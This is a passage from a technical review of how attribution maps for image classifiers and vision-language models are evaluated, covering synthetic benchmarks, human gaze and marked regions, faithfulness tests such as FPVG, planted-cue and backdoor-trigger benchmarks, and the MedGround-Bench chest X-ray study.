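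Other synthetic tests are narrower. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs small hand-built or engineered networks with matching data, and each pair isolates one type of behaviour. It also uncovered an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. *XAI-TRIS* uses linear and non-linear image problems to measure how often methods highlight pixels that carry no information about the answer.

### What carries over to transformers

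The Relation Network has no attention layers, so the CLEVR-XAI results do not cover rollout or gradient-weighted attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) lists CLEVR-XAI among the benchmarks that tested only convolutional networks. The study ran 13 methods on eight image classifiers and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for vision transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on most of these models against bounding boxes, but pixel-level masks showed that this was largely because the box test was too easy. They located objects poorly on these finer masks, which agrees with CLEVR-XAI. Rollout gave stable maps but located objects poorly.

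*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) was more reassuring, finding that most methods kept roughly the same rank when the architecture changed from a convolutional network to a transformer. The notable exceptions were the Grad-CAM family, which is at the bottom of the CLEVR-XAI table, and relevance propagation, which is at the top. The two studies used different models and metrics, so they do not directly contradict each other, but neither supports assuming that relevance propagation will still rank first on a different architecture. *AnswerMap* cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which plain relevance propagation on vision transformers was barely better than random, while gradient-weighted attention was the best of its family. The later rules for attention layers may close this gap, but they amount to a new method that needs its own test.

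*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), a paper for the August 2026 ICPR conference, extends the hand-built approach to transformers. It presents a designed image classifier in convolutional and vision transformer versions, both with exact reference maps. The paper again finds that attribution methods highlight all copies of a pattern when only some contribute, and that they fail to show when an image belongs to a class because something is absent. It also reports that the methods explain non-linear relationships incorrectly and that their accuracy differs between pixels that count for an answer and pixels that count against it. However, a classifier of this kind doesn't read questions, so it can't be used to test whether a map moves to a different object when the question changes, which was the main strength of CLEVR-XAI.

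To use mass accuracy on a VLM, one has to deal with patches that lie partly on an object. *OGAM* (2026) does this for vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Let $a_p$ be the gradient-weighted attention on patch $p$, scaled to sum to 1, and let $c_{p,o}$ be the fraction of the patch that object $o$ covers in the simulator. The object's share is then

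$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\, c_{p,o}.$$

If a patch holds 0.4 of the attention and the named cup covers half of the patch, the patch adds 0.2 to the cup's share. *OGAM* uses this share to monitor the policy, treating attention on the wrong object as a warning sign. CLEVR-XAI assumes that the model relies on the right objects and uses almost the same measure to evaluate the attribution map. A low share alone does not show whether the policy is focusing on the wrong object or the map is inaccurate.

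Some evidence suggests that VLMs attend to the object they are describing. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) studied VLMs on synthetic scenes in which each object covers four patches. While the model was describing an object, one group of attention heads attended mainly to that object's patches. Another group attended to the words that described the previous object, apparently to determine which object comes next. The first group's behavior fits the assumption behind CLEVR-XAI. The second group's behavior suggests that a VLM's answer may depend partly on the text, and a mask over the image cannot show that dependence.

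The evidence is less encouraging for counting. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) measured how much attention and Grad-CAM maps overlap with the objects in synthetic scenes, while varying the amount of detail in the prompt. Adding details about the background generally reduced the Grad-CAM maps' overlap with the objects. Changing the prompt affected the maps similarly in scenes with fewer than 10 objects and in scenes with more than 30, although the relative counting error was much lower in the scenes with fewer objects. A map can therefore cover the right objects about as well when the model miscounts them as when it counts them correctly.

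## Human gaze and human-marked regions as the reference

A photograph has no program recording which objects a question is about, so researchers usually ask people to provide a reference region. The region depends on the task people are given. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the question "What is the name of the restaurant?" A person's eyes may pass over other buildings before settling on the restaurant, but the same person would probably mark only the sign if asked to mark the evidence for the answer.

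### Sharpening, looking and marking

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected the VQA-HAT dataset without an eye tracker. For about 60,000 questions from VQA, online workers saw the question with a blurred photograph and rubbed the mouse over the parts they wanted to sharpen. Each attention map shows which parts a worker sharpened.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the sharpening task and had other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. Workers who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. People answered 75.2% of questions correctly from these workers' images. When workers also saw the correct answer, accuracy rose to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% that people reached with the original photographs. When workers saw both the answer and the sharp original,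 accuracy fell to 71.2%, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine what someone without the original would need. The best version told workers to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. Its maps therefore mark regions that are roughly sufficient for a person to answer the question, chosen by someone who already knew the answer.

A single gaze map combines where people look while searching for the relevant objects with where they look during later reasoning steps. In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tracked the gaze of 20 people in a virtual-reality headset as they answered 1,422 questions from GQA. Participants read each question, viewed the photograph for three seconds and then answered. The relevant objects covered at most 4% of the image. In the first second, people explored the image and often looked away from these objects. In the next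 second, they looked mainly at the objects needed for the early reasoning steps. In the last second, those who answered correctly moved on to the objects needed for the later steps.

*VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) recorded the gaze of 49 people on both the words and the image for 3,990 VQA questions. To check that the viewed regions contained enough to answer the questions, the researchers masked everything else in 300 images and showed the masked images to two new participants. Their accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 63.9% for the participants who had seen the full images. *GazeVLM* (Wang, Qi and Chen, 2025) includes a more recent set of 718 questions about 268 images, with gaze from a wearable eye tracker, but the set is meant for guiding a VLM with the user's gaze.

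For the VQA-X dataset, Park and colleagues asked people to outline the objects or regions that best justify a given answer. The annotators saw the whole image and the answer, so their outlines leave out the stray strokes and the regions people sharpened while looking for the answer in the sharpening task. Each image has outlines from three people.

Boxes tied to questions take the least work to produce. In GQA, a program derives them from the scene graph for most questions. The 2024 dataset Visual CoT has boxes that people drew around the evidence, many of them in documents, receipts and photographs containing text. A box may include much more than the evidence and may leave out other objects that would support the same answer.

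### Three scores that a useless map can pass

The sharpening and gaze studies mostly use rank correlation. One divides both maps into the same grid of $n$ cells, ranks the cells by score, and computes Spearman's coefficient. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

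Rank correlation gives every cell equal weight, including the many that people consider unimportant. Suppose a map ranks the 196 cells of a 14 × 14 grid in the same order as people do, except that it moves the four cells people ranked highest to the bottom. Its rank correlation with the human ranking is still 0.88, even if those four cells contain the traffic light the question is about.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring point in the map. It counts a hit if that point lies inside the reference region, and reports the share of images with a hit. Intersection over union is stricter about the map's extent but less strict in other respects. CLEVR-XAI avoided it because it rewards maps for filling an object's outline.

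Consider a photograph in which a bus fills the central 10 × 10 cells of the same grid. The question asks for the route number, which takes up four cells, but the reference is a box around the bus. One map always marks the central 8 × 8 cells of any image, and another marks only the route number:

| Map | Pointing game | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of every image | Hit | 64/100 = 0.64 |
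| Route number only | Hit | 4/100 = 0.04 |

The maps score the same on the pointing game, but the one that ignores the image gets a much higher overlap score. A random point would hit the box 51% of the time. If three quarters of a benchmark's questions concern large central objects like this bus, the centre map scores at least 75% on the pointing game. Scores on large boxes therefore mean little unless they are reported with the scores of a random map and a centre map.

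The effect of the centre is just as visible in real data. Das and colleagues compared the human maps in VQA-HAT with maps from two VQA models of the time, SAN and HieCoAtt, and from a saliency model that predicts where people look when they view a photograph freely, with no question to answer. The last column leaves out human maps that correlate positively with a centre map.

| Map compared with a human map | All questions | Without centre-leaning human maps |
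|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |
| Saliency model that never sees the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Centre map | 0.458 | not reported |
| HieCoAtt attention (best of three versions) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| SAN attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Random map | 0.000 | not reported |

Das and colleagues concluded that the models did not attend to the same image regions as people. They tested small attention networks that predate transformers, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The ranking still matters, because a map made without the question agreed with human attention almost twice as well as the attention maps of models that were given the question.

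Their correction reverses the order, but it partly guarantees this result. Removing all centre-leaning human maps leaves those that lean towards the edges, so any attribution map with a centre bias will score poorly. A gentler control would score each attribution map against two human maps, one for the same question and one for a different question about the same image. Centre bias and eye-catching objects would raise both scores, so the difference between them would show how much of the agreement depends on the question.

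The choice of human reference also limits how high a map can score. On shared images, Sood and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.769 between their own participants. Their maps had a mean correlation of 0.710 with the gaze maps from AiR and 0.612 with the sharpened regions from VQA-HAT. A model's map that perfectly matched one kind of human map would therefore correlate only moderately with another.

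They also compared the image attention of five VQA models with human gaze. The most accurate model, a version of MCAN that processes the image as a grid, had the lowest correlation with human gaze (0.509). A single synthetic fixation at the centre reached 0.473. Another version, which processes detected objects, was less accurate (67.2% compared with 70.2%) but had the highest correlation (0.602). Some of this advantage may come from the detector, whose boxes place the map on objects before the model assigns any attention weights.

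### Checking that the answer depends on the region

All the scores so far take it for granted that the model used the region. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, test this assumption instead. Their measure, FPVG, applies to models that receive an image as a set of detected objects, and it requires three runs for each question:

1. The model answers with all detected objects, which gives $\hat a_{\text{all}}$.
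2. It answers with only the relevant objects, which gives $\hat a_{\text{rel}}$.
3. It answers with only the irrelevant objects, which gives $\hat a_{\text{irrel}}$.

The question passes if

$$\hat a_{\text{all}} = \hat a_{\text{rel}} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat a_{\text{all}} \neq \hat a_{\text{irrel}}.$$

The first condition tests whether the relevant objects are sufficient for the model's answer, and the second tests whether the model still gives that answer without them. Neither requires the answer to be correct. A detected object counts as relevant if its intersection over union with one of the relevant boxes supplied by GQA exceeds 0.5, and as irrelevant only if it covers at most a quarter of each box. On average, one detector finds 91 objects per image, of which 5 are relevant, 62 are irrelevant and the rest belong to neither set.

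The third run is needed because a model that ignores the image always passes the first condition. For UpDn, a simple attention model, 17.5% of questions in a smaller version of GQA passed, but 77.6% would have passed without the third run.

These are the results on GQA for models that use the same detector:

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Questions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMN | Transformer with separate reasoning modules | 68.5% | 28.2% |
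| MCAN | Transformer | 66.2% | 26.4% |
| MAC | Multi-step attention | 60.2% | 22.6% |
| VLR | Symbolic program | 57.3% | 36.2% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | Attention, trained to rely on relevant objects | 57.1% | 32.6% |
| DFOL | Neural network with a symbolic program | 55.8% | 30.2% |
| UpDn with HINT | Attention, trained to match relevant objects | 55.6% | 26.0% |
| UpDn | Attention | 55.5% | 25.4% |

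Accuracy is a poor guide to how many questions pass the test. OSCAR+, a pretrained transformer with a stronger detector, answered 70.5% of all questions correctly, but about seven in ten of its correct answers failed the test. Given only the irrelevant objects, it was still right half the time. GQA's boxes would therefore be a doubtful reference for scoring OSCAR+'s attribution maps on most of the questions it answered correctly.

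FPVG can also fail a well-grounded model. A model asked "Is the cup red?" about a blue cup should answer "no", and it may reasonably answer "no" again when the cup is missing. Even a random guess between two answers would match the original half the time. Reich and colleagues also describe a question about the colour of a jersey for which GQA marks one football player, but teammates in the "irrelevant" set wear the same jersey. The pass rate also depends on the object detector, and UpDn's rises from 25.4% to 33.2% with the detector OSCAR+ uses. These pass rates are therefore rough estimates of how often a model relies on the marked objects.

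The split between questions that pass and those that fail still seems meaningful. Reich and colleagues trained UpDn on a version of GQA in which the usual answers differ between training and test. Accuracy fell from about 57% on familiar answer patterns to 44% on unfamiliar ones for questions that passed, and from 53% to 30% for those that failed. The larger drop is what one would expect if the model had answered many of the failing questions from its language prior.

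The most useful result for attribution maps comes from a check Reich and colleagues ran to validate FPVG. They ranked UpDn's input objects with three methods and measured what share of the $N$ relevant objects appeared in the top $N$.

| Method | Questions that pass | Questions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9% | 26.6% |
| Removing one object at a time | 29.8% | 16.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 10.4% | 8.5% |

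On the questions that pass, the relevant objects evidently matter to the model, so a faithful map should usually rank them high. Grad-CAM hardly ranks them high, and it barely distinguishes the two groups. Redundancy probably explains the weak result for removing single objects, as it did with the two cups. A detector often draws several boxes around one object, so removing one leaves the others in place.

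Conditioning on FPVG this way makes human-marked regions a fairer reference, but the comparison covers only one model, which has a single attention step. That comparison would be harder to run on VLMs that process image patches, because the result would also depend on what fills the masked regions.

### Training models to look where people look

If human-marked regions show what a good answer needs, training a model to rely on them should make it more accurate. By 2019, results from two methods seemed to confirm this. HINT penalises a model if the gradients of the correct answer rank image regions differently from people. SCR penalises it if a region people consider unimportant affects the correct answer more than an important one, or if the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the correct one. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CP, a version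 of VQA whose most common answers differ between training and test, so that relying on a language prior learned in training leads to wrong answers.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately bad regions. In one variant they inverted the human scores, so the model learned to rely on regions people considered irrelevant. In two others they used random scores, drawn either once or again for each pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs, for UpDn trained with each method.

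| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human-based | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of region were not statistically significant, and any two variants of the same method were both right or both wrong on about nine in ten test questions. This doesn't prove that the kinds of region work equally well, but the largest difference between them was 0.2 percentage points, while the gain over using no regions was at least 7.9 points.

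Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as a side effect of making training harder. Training with HINT and human regions lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, which suggests that the model partly lost its language prior. On ordinary VQA, where the prior helps, the same training lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test their explanation, they dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes every answer's score towards zero. Applying this penalty to only 1% of the training questions raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%.

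Training with human regions had some effect on which regions influenced the model's answers. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the largest gradient for a correct answer was among the three that mattered most to people. This happened more often after training with human regions than with the others, but for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. The FPVG results were similar, with HINT raising UpDn's pass rate by only 0.6 points.

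Training towards relevant regions can still help. VisFIS, which combines several such objectives, raised UpDn's pass rate by 7.1 points. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because the features from a detected object often lack the information given in its annotation. For example, a model might learn to rely on the box around a red car even though the detector's features for that box do not reveal the car's colour. They find that grounding methods can be much more effective once training and testing correct for this.

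Higher accuracy after training with human regions does not show that the regions were right, let alone that an attribution map matching them is faithful. Chen and colleagues trained UpDn to attend to GQA's relevant objects step by step, which raised its accuracy on GQA from 51.3% to 53.5%. That gain needs a control trained with boxes from other questions, as does the box-based reward in *Saliency-R1*.

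### The right region and the wrong answer

People who answer correctly tend to look more at the relevant objects. Chen and colleagues scored gaze maps by how many standard deviations the average value inside the box around a relevant object was above the average for the whole image. For steps that read a property from an object, such as its colour, the score was 4.17 for people who answered correctly and 2.03 for those who didn't. The attention of models that read the image as a grid scored below 0.75 on every type of step, and its correlation with correct answers was weak and, for some types, negative.

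Current VLMs attend to relevant regions much more reliably, but they can still answer incorrectly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the attention that several VLMs gave to image tokens inside and outside the boxes in Visual CoT. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the boxes received much more attention than those outside, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, a model attended to the right part of the image but made up an answer from words that often appear together.

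The area under the ROC curve measures how well attention locates the evidence. It is the probability that a random token inside the box receives more attention than a random one outside, so chance is 50%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging attention over the first half of the layers gave 59.4%, and averaging over the second half gave 79.5%. Selecting the best tenth of the layers on a small set of annotated questions, then cleaning up the map, raised the score to 85.2%. These layers were chosen for their agreement with the boxes, which does not show that they matter more to the answer than the others.

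The paper interprets the result to mean that the model perceives the evidence but fails to use it. The model may instead have misread the region, as in the cases from *SPD-Faith Bench*, and the map would score well against the box either way.

The method built on this finding darkens the parts of the image that receive little attention and reruns the question. Accuracy rose for all eight VLMs tested, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 11.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the largest gain. But Liu and colleagues could not easily extract attention from LLaVA-NeXT, so they darkened its images using maps from Qwen2.5-VL. A map can therefore highlight the right evidence and improve a model's answers without describing that model.

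In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sharply focused attention map is a sign of a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured focus by how evenly attention spreads over the image and by how many separate clusters remain after applying a threshold. Over 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with either the spread (−0.012) or the number of clusters (0.001, 95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). Much the same team reports these figures from the same data in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), so that paper adds no independent evidence.

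Pooling different tasks could hide opposite trends, but the result was the same on POPE alone, where focus predicted whether answers were correct no better than chance for all three models. A classifier that read LLaVA's hidden state predicted correctness with an area under the ROC curve of 0.956, so the model contained information about correctness that the sharpness of its attention did not reveal. A more complex classifier using detailed attention features from all 32 layers reached 0.725.

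The patches with the most attention still had some effect on the models' answers. Masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, although masking any 30% of an image would probably lower accuracy somewhat.

The study measured how concentrated attention was but not where it fell, so a map tightly focused on the wrong object counted as sharp. It also covered only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Its finding is a reason for users not to trust an answer more because the heatmap looks tidy. The Visual CoT results suggest a drawback of scoring maps only on correctly answered questions, since the model may also have used the marked region in many of the questions it got wrong.

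### What agreement with people can establish

Plausibility is whether people find a map convincing, so human regions are the natural standard for it. They can also help measure usefulness. Park and colleagues showed people a question, an image and the correct answer, and asked them to guess whether a model had answered correctly. The participants were right 57.5% of the time without an explanation, 61.5% with a written explanation from a model without an attention map, and 70.0% with an explanation that combined text and a map.

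The same system shows why agreement with people is a poor measure of faithfulness. It answers the question using one attention map, then computes a second map to write its explanation. The second map plays no part in producing the answer, yet on VQA-X it had a higher rank correlation with the human outlines (0.342) than the first map did (0.221).

Human-marked boxes can still partly test faithfulness when the model has to use the marked region to answer correctly, as with the colour questions in CLEVR. Suppose a VLM correctly reads the total from a receipt, and the number appears only once and can't be guessed or calculated from other entries. An attribution map that gives those pixels no weight has missed something the answer depended on. A map that matches the box well is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a text detector could find the same number without using the VLM at all.

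For most questions about photographs, a model can find the answer using evidence outside the region a human marked. The human reference is the same for every model, so if one VLM recognises a kitchen by its oven and another by its tiles, a faithful map for at least one of them will disagree with the annotator's box. Explanations of wrong answers are even harder to evaluate, because an annotator can mark the evidence for the correct answer but not for the model's mistake. Some researchers therefore treat a human region as provisional until they confirm that the model uses it, for instance by keeping radiologists' boxes only after a causal check on the model.

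## Reference regions taken from what the model does

A box that a radiologist draws on an X-ray shows where a disease is visible, but not whether a VLM used that area. To base reference regions on the model's behavior, researchers have planted cues that the model must use, kept only the human-marked regions whose removal changes its answer, and prompted the model to point to a region.

### Planted cues

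Suppose a general hospital and a cancer centre both supply X-rays, and the cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images. A model trained to detect cancer may learn to look for the timestamp. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) added such cues to a dataset, trained models on it, and checked whether attribution maps highlighted the cues.

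Adding a cue to an image does not ensure that the model relies on it, because the model may still use the original content. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird photographs, which matched the backgrounds to the classes and treated the background as the correct region. A model they trained on those images was highly accurate when shown only the backgrounds, but also when shown only the animals.

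They therefore also changed the labels. With two classes, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added the cue according to the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the cue. Zhang and colleagues, who set network weights by hand, list this study among those whose models might have learned unintended features. The relabelling largely rules that out.

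The reference region has to include every place where the cue could have appeared. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can answer "negative" because the top is empty. An attribution map that highlights the empty area at the top is then correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks on pairs of similar bird species with $r = 0.5$. The cue was a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue, always in part of the image and only in the positive class. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all of a map's total absolute score should lie in the reference region, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the score on average in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place about 40%. The methods often detected a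 watermark better than its absence.

The design also gives a prediction when the original content is partly useful. Take accuracy as the quantity to divide between cue and content, and let $r = 0.8$. A perfect model has an accuracy of 1 with the cue alone, at most 0.8 with the content alone and 0.5 with neither. The cue's Shapley value is then at least

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.8)\big] = 0.35,$$

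or 70% of the total gain of 0.5. In general the cue's share is at least $1.5 - r$. SHAP's scores fell as $r$ rose when the cue was a watermark, but showed no such trend for the other cues, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

A planted cue can also settle what should replace a removed region, because the original image without the cue supplies the pixels. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained image classifiers to output a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern is present. In images with the trigger, they then replaced the map's top-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean original. If the map is good, this removes the trigger and the classifier returns to the correct class. They measure both the fall in the trigger's class and the recovery of the correct class,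 because replacing pixels that merely disturb the network when changed could cause the first without the second.

These tests used image classifiers. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent with a VLM in *Which Modality Decides?*. They attached a small classifier to the final-token vector of Gemma-3-4B and planted two image cues. One was a 3 × 3 pixel marker in the corner of handwritten digits, which indicated the class "0" in 2% of the inputs. The other cue indicated "abnormal" and was a hospital code burned into 6% of the chest X-rays in a collection of 2,182 studies.

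To avoid assuming that the model had learned the cues, they tested maps only on inputs where the model's prediction followed the cue against the other evidence, such as when it classified a 7 with the marker as a 0. This happened for 83% of the digits and 97% of the X-rays. The table gives the intersection over union between each method's region and the planted cue.

| Method | Marker on digits | Code on X-rays |
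|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits (the paper's method) | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Input times gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's method uses a diffusion model to search for small edits that change the prediction, and takes the edited area as the map. This test favors it, because the marker is by design a small area whose removal changes the prediction. A method that scores blocks of 7 × 7 pixels cannot exceed 9/49 = 0.18 on a 3 × 3 marker, even if it picks the right block every time. The test pools held at most 15 digits and 10 X-rays per group, so the results are weak evidence of how the weaker methods rank against each other. The check that each prediction follows the cue is the part most worth copying.

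A VLM that writes its answers may not need special training for such a test, because it may already follow text pasted into a photograph. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures this by taking the error when the pasted word names an absent object and subtracting the error when it names an object that is present. The paper does not score attribution maps. But in images where the wrong word changes the answer and the right word does not, a faithful map should highlight the pasted word, whose position is known exactly.

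A method that finds a planted cue, such as a watermark, may still miss the evidence for a question about how two objects relate. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a preliminary check before explaining the real model. A method that fails it is hard to trust on anything subtler.

### Keeping only the regions that change the answer

Instead of planting a cue, one can start from regions that people marked and discard those the model doesn't depend on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built MedGround-Bench this way. They took three chest X-ray datasets with expert boxes (ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR) and turned each marked finding into a question such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?", where cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. A question stays in the benchmark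 for a given model only if it passes three filters:

1. The model answers it correctly.
2. The answer flips when RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, repaints the inside of the expert boxes without the finding.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit repaints everything outside the boxes, once with the prompt to remove the finding and once with the prompt to remove any abnormality.

The second filter tests whether the region is necessary, and the third comes close to testing whether it is sufficient. For the two cups discussed earlier, defining relevance by necessity gave a different map from defining it by sufficiency. A region that is both necessary and sufficient gets full credit under either definition, and under a Shapley value that divides the credit between the region and the rest of the image. The filters therefore select questions on which the main definitions of relevance agree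 about the region as a whole.

Xiong and colleagues applied the filters to six VLMs with open weights: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma, which is trained on medical data. Of 6,170 source questions per model, about 5% passed. This left 1,880 samples in which the model answers directly and 2,060 in which it reasons step by step first, for a total of 3,940. They then ran 11 existing attribution methods and their own method, MedFocus, and compared the resulting boxes with the expert boxes. Precision is the share of the method's area that lies inside the expert boxes, and recall is the share of the expert boxes that the method covers. These are the results for direct answers, in percent:

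| Method | ImaGenome, IoU | ImaGenome, precision | ImaGenome, recall | VinDr-CXR, IoU | PadChest-GR, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 64.65 | 80.06 | 14.86 | 33.02 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Model names the region, MedSAM outlines it | 37.62 | 46.62 | 74.64 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.54 | 44.40 | 65.42 | 7.40 | 18.28 |
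| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| RISE | 19.17 | 50.35 | 24.18 | 10.14 | 16.80 |
| Attention of the best head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
| Model writes box coordinates | 8.24 | 15.24 | 17.73 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| Relevance propagation | 5.67 | 22.61 | 6.84 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |

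(IoU is intersection over union.) Gradient-weighted attention seems to be the best of the existing methods on ImaGenome, but its three numbers show that it found nothing. If a box $B$ contains the whole reference region $G$, their intersection is $G$ and their union is $B$, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G|}{|B|} = \text{precision}, \qquad \text{recall} = 1.$$

The table shows this pattern, which repeats on the other two datasets, where recall is exactly 100%. The box evidently covers nearly the whole image every time. Its IoU of 39.24 then reflects only that the expert boxes in the retained ImaGenome samples fill about 39% of the image. On VinDr-CXR, where the expert boxes mark smaller areas, the same uninformative box scores 7.73.

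A map may be better than the box drawn from it. Xiong and colleagues keep roughly the top tenth of a map's pixels, join those that touch and draw a box around each group. A thin trail of high scores from one corner to the opposite corner would therefore produce a box over the entire image. Mass accuracy, which CLEVR-XAI uses, would not require drawing boxes.

The whole-image box also provides a baseline for the other methods, scoring about 26.3 averaged over all 1,880 samples. To test whether their fixed threshold had been unfair, Xiong and colleagues tuned it for three methods on separate questions. Tuning raised integrated gradients from 13.2 to 26.4, occlusion from 20.4 to 25.8 and the best attention head from 14.0 to 25.3, all close to the whole-image score. Only MedFocus, at 37.9, scores clearly higher.

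The maps still contain some information. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion marks lies inside the expert boxes, which cover 39% of the image. Its recall is low because it marks only part of the region. The filters show that the answer depends on something inside the boxes, but it may not depend on everything inside them, so IoU can penalise a faithful map here, as it can in CLEVR. Precision is a better measure of faithfulness on this benchmark, and occlusion has higher precision than MedFocus on both VinDr-CXR (22.1 against 16.0) and PadChest-GR (44.0 against 41.1).

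### What MedFocus gets from its list of regions

MedFocus chooses from a fixed list of 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and four combinations, such as both lungs. It finds them in a new X-ray by matching it to a normal one with known regions, and then refines the outlines with MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images. For each region $c$ it blacks out the surrounding box, keeps the text of the original response $y$ fixed and adds up the falls in log-probability:

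$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t} \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde x_c, q, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\tilde x_c$ is the X-ray without the region. The region with the largest $\Delta_c$ becomes the map. If no region lowers the probability of the response by more than a quarter, MedFocus returns the whole image.

MedFocus takes its list of regions and its normal X-rays from ImaGenome, which is also one of the three test sets. ImaGenome's findings are tied to the same regions, so MedFocus can often select the correct box almost exactly, while occlusion has to assemble it from small squares. This probably explains much of MedFocus's 15-point lead on ImaGenome. On VinDr-CXR, it leads occlusion by only 1.2 points. On PadChest-GR, it still leads the whole-image box by 10 points, so the list is not the only source of its success.

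Comparing MedFocus with a simpler baseline could clarify how much its interventions contribute. Lungs are part of the expert region in 767 of the 804 ImaGenome samples, and MedFocus selects one or both lungs most of the time. A map that marks both lungs in every X-ray without using the VLM might therefore do well, just as a map of the image centre did against human gaze. Choosing at random from the 15 options would be another useful baseline.

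MedFocus and the benchmark both remove regions and check how the answer changes, which could also make the evaluation circular, but the ablation gives some evidence against this. When MedFocus used RadEdit, the editor used for the filters, its IoU fell from 37.9 to 32.3. If its main advantage were matching the benchmark's intervention, IoU should have risen. When Xiong and colleagues blacked out the selected region, the original answer's mean probability was 0.22, compared with 0.57 when they blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. MedFocus therefore finds regions that affect the model's answer, even if the size of its lead is hard to interpret.

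### Which questions survive the filters

A benchmark that keeps 5% of its questions covers unusual cases. RadEdit repaints all of a finding's boxes at once, so a question can pass the filters even if the model relies on several marked regions together. But the filters remove questions where a sign of the disease outside the boxes is enough by itself for a "yes", because the edit leaves that sign in place. They can also remove questions that depend on the whole image. Xiong and colleagues mention the ratio of heart width to chest width, which radiologists use to judge cardiomegaly and which no box around the heart fully captures. Attribution is probably easiest where the marked regions decide the answer, so a method that fails on these questions has a real problem, but one that succeeds may still fail on the other 95%.

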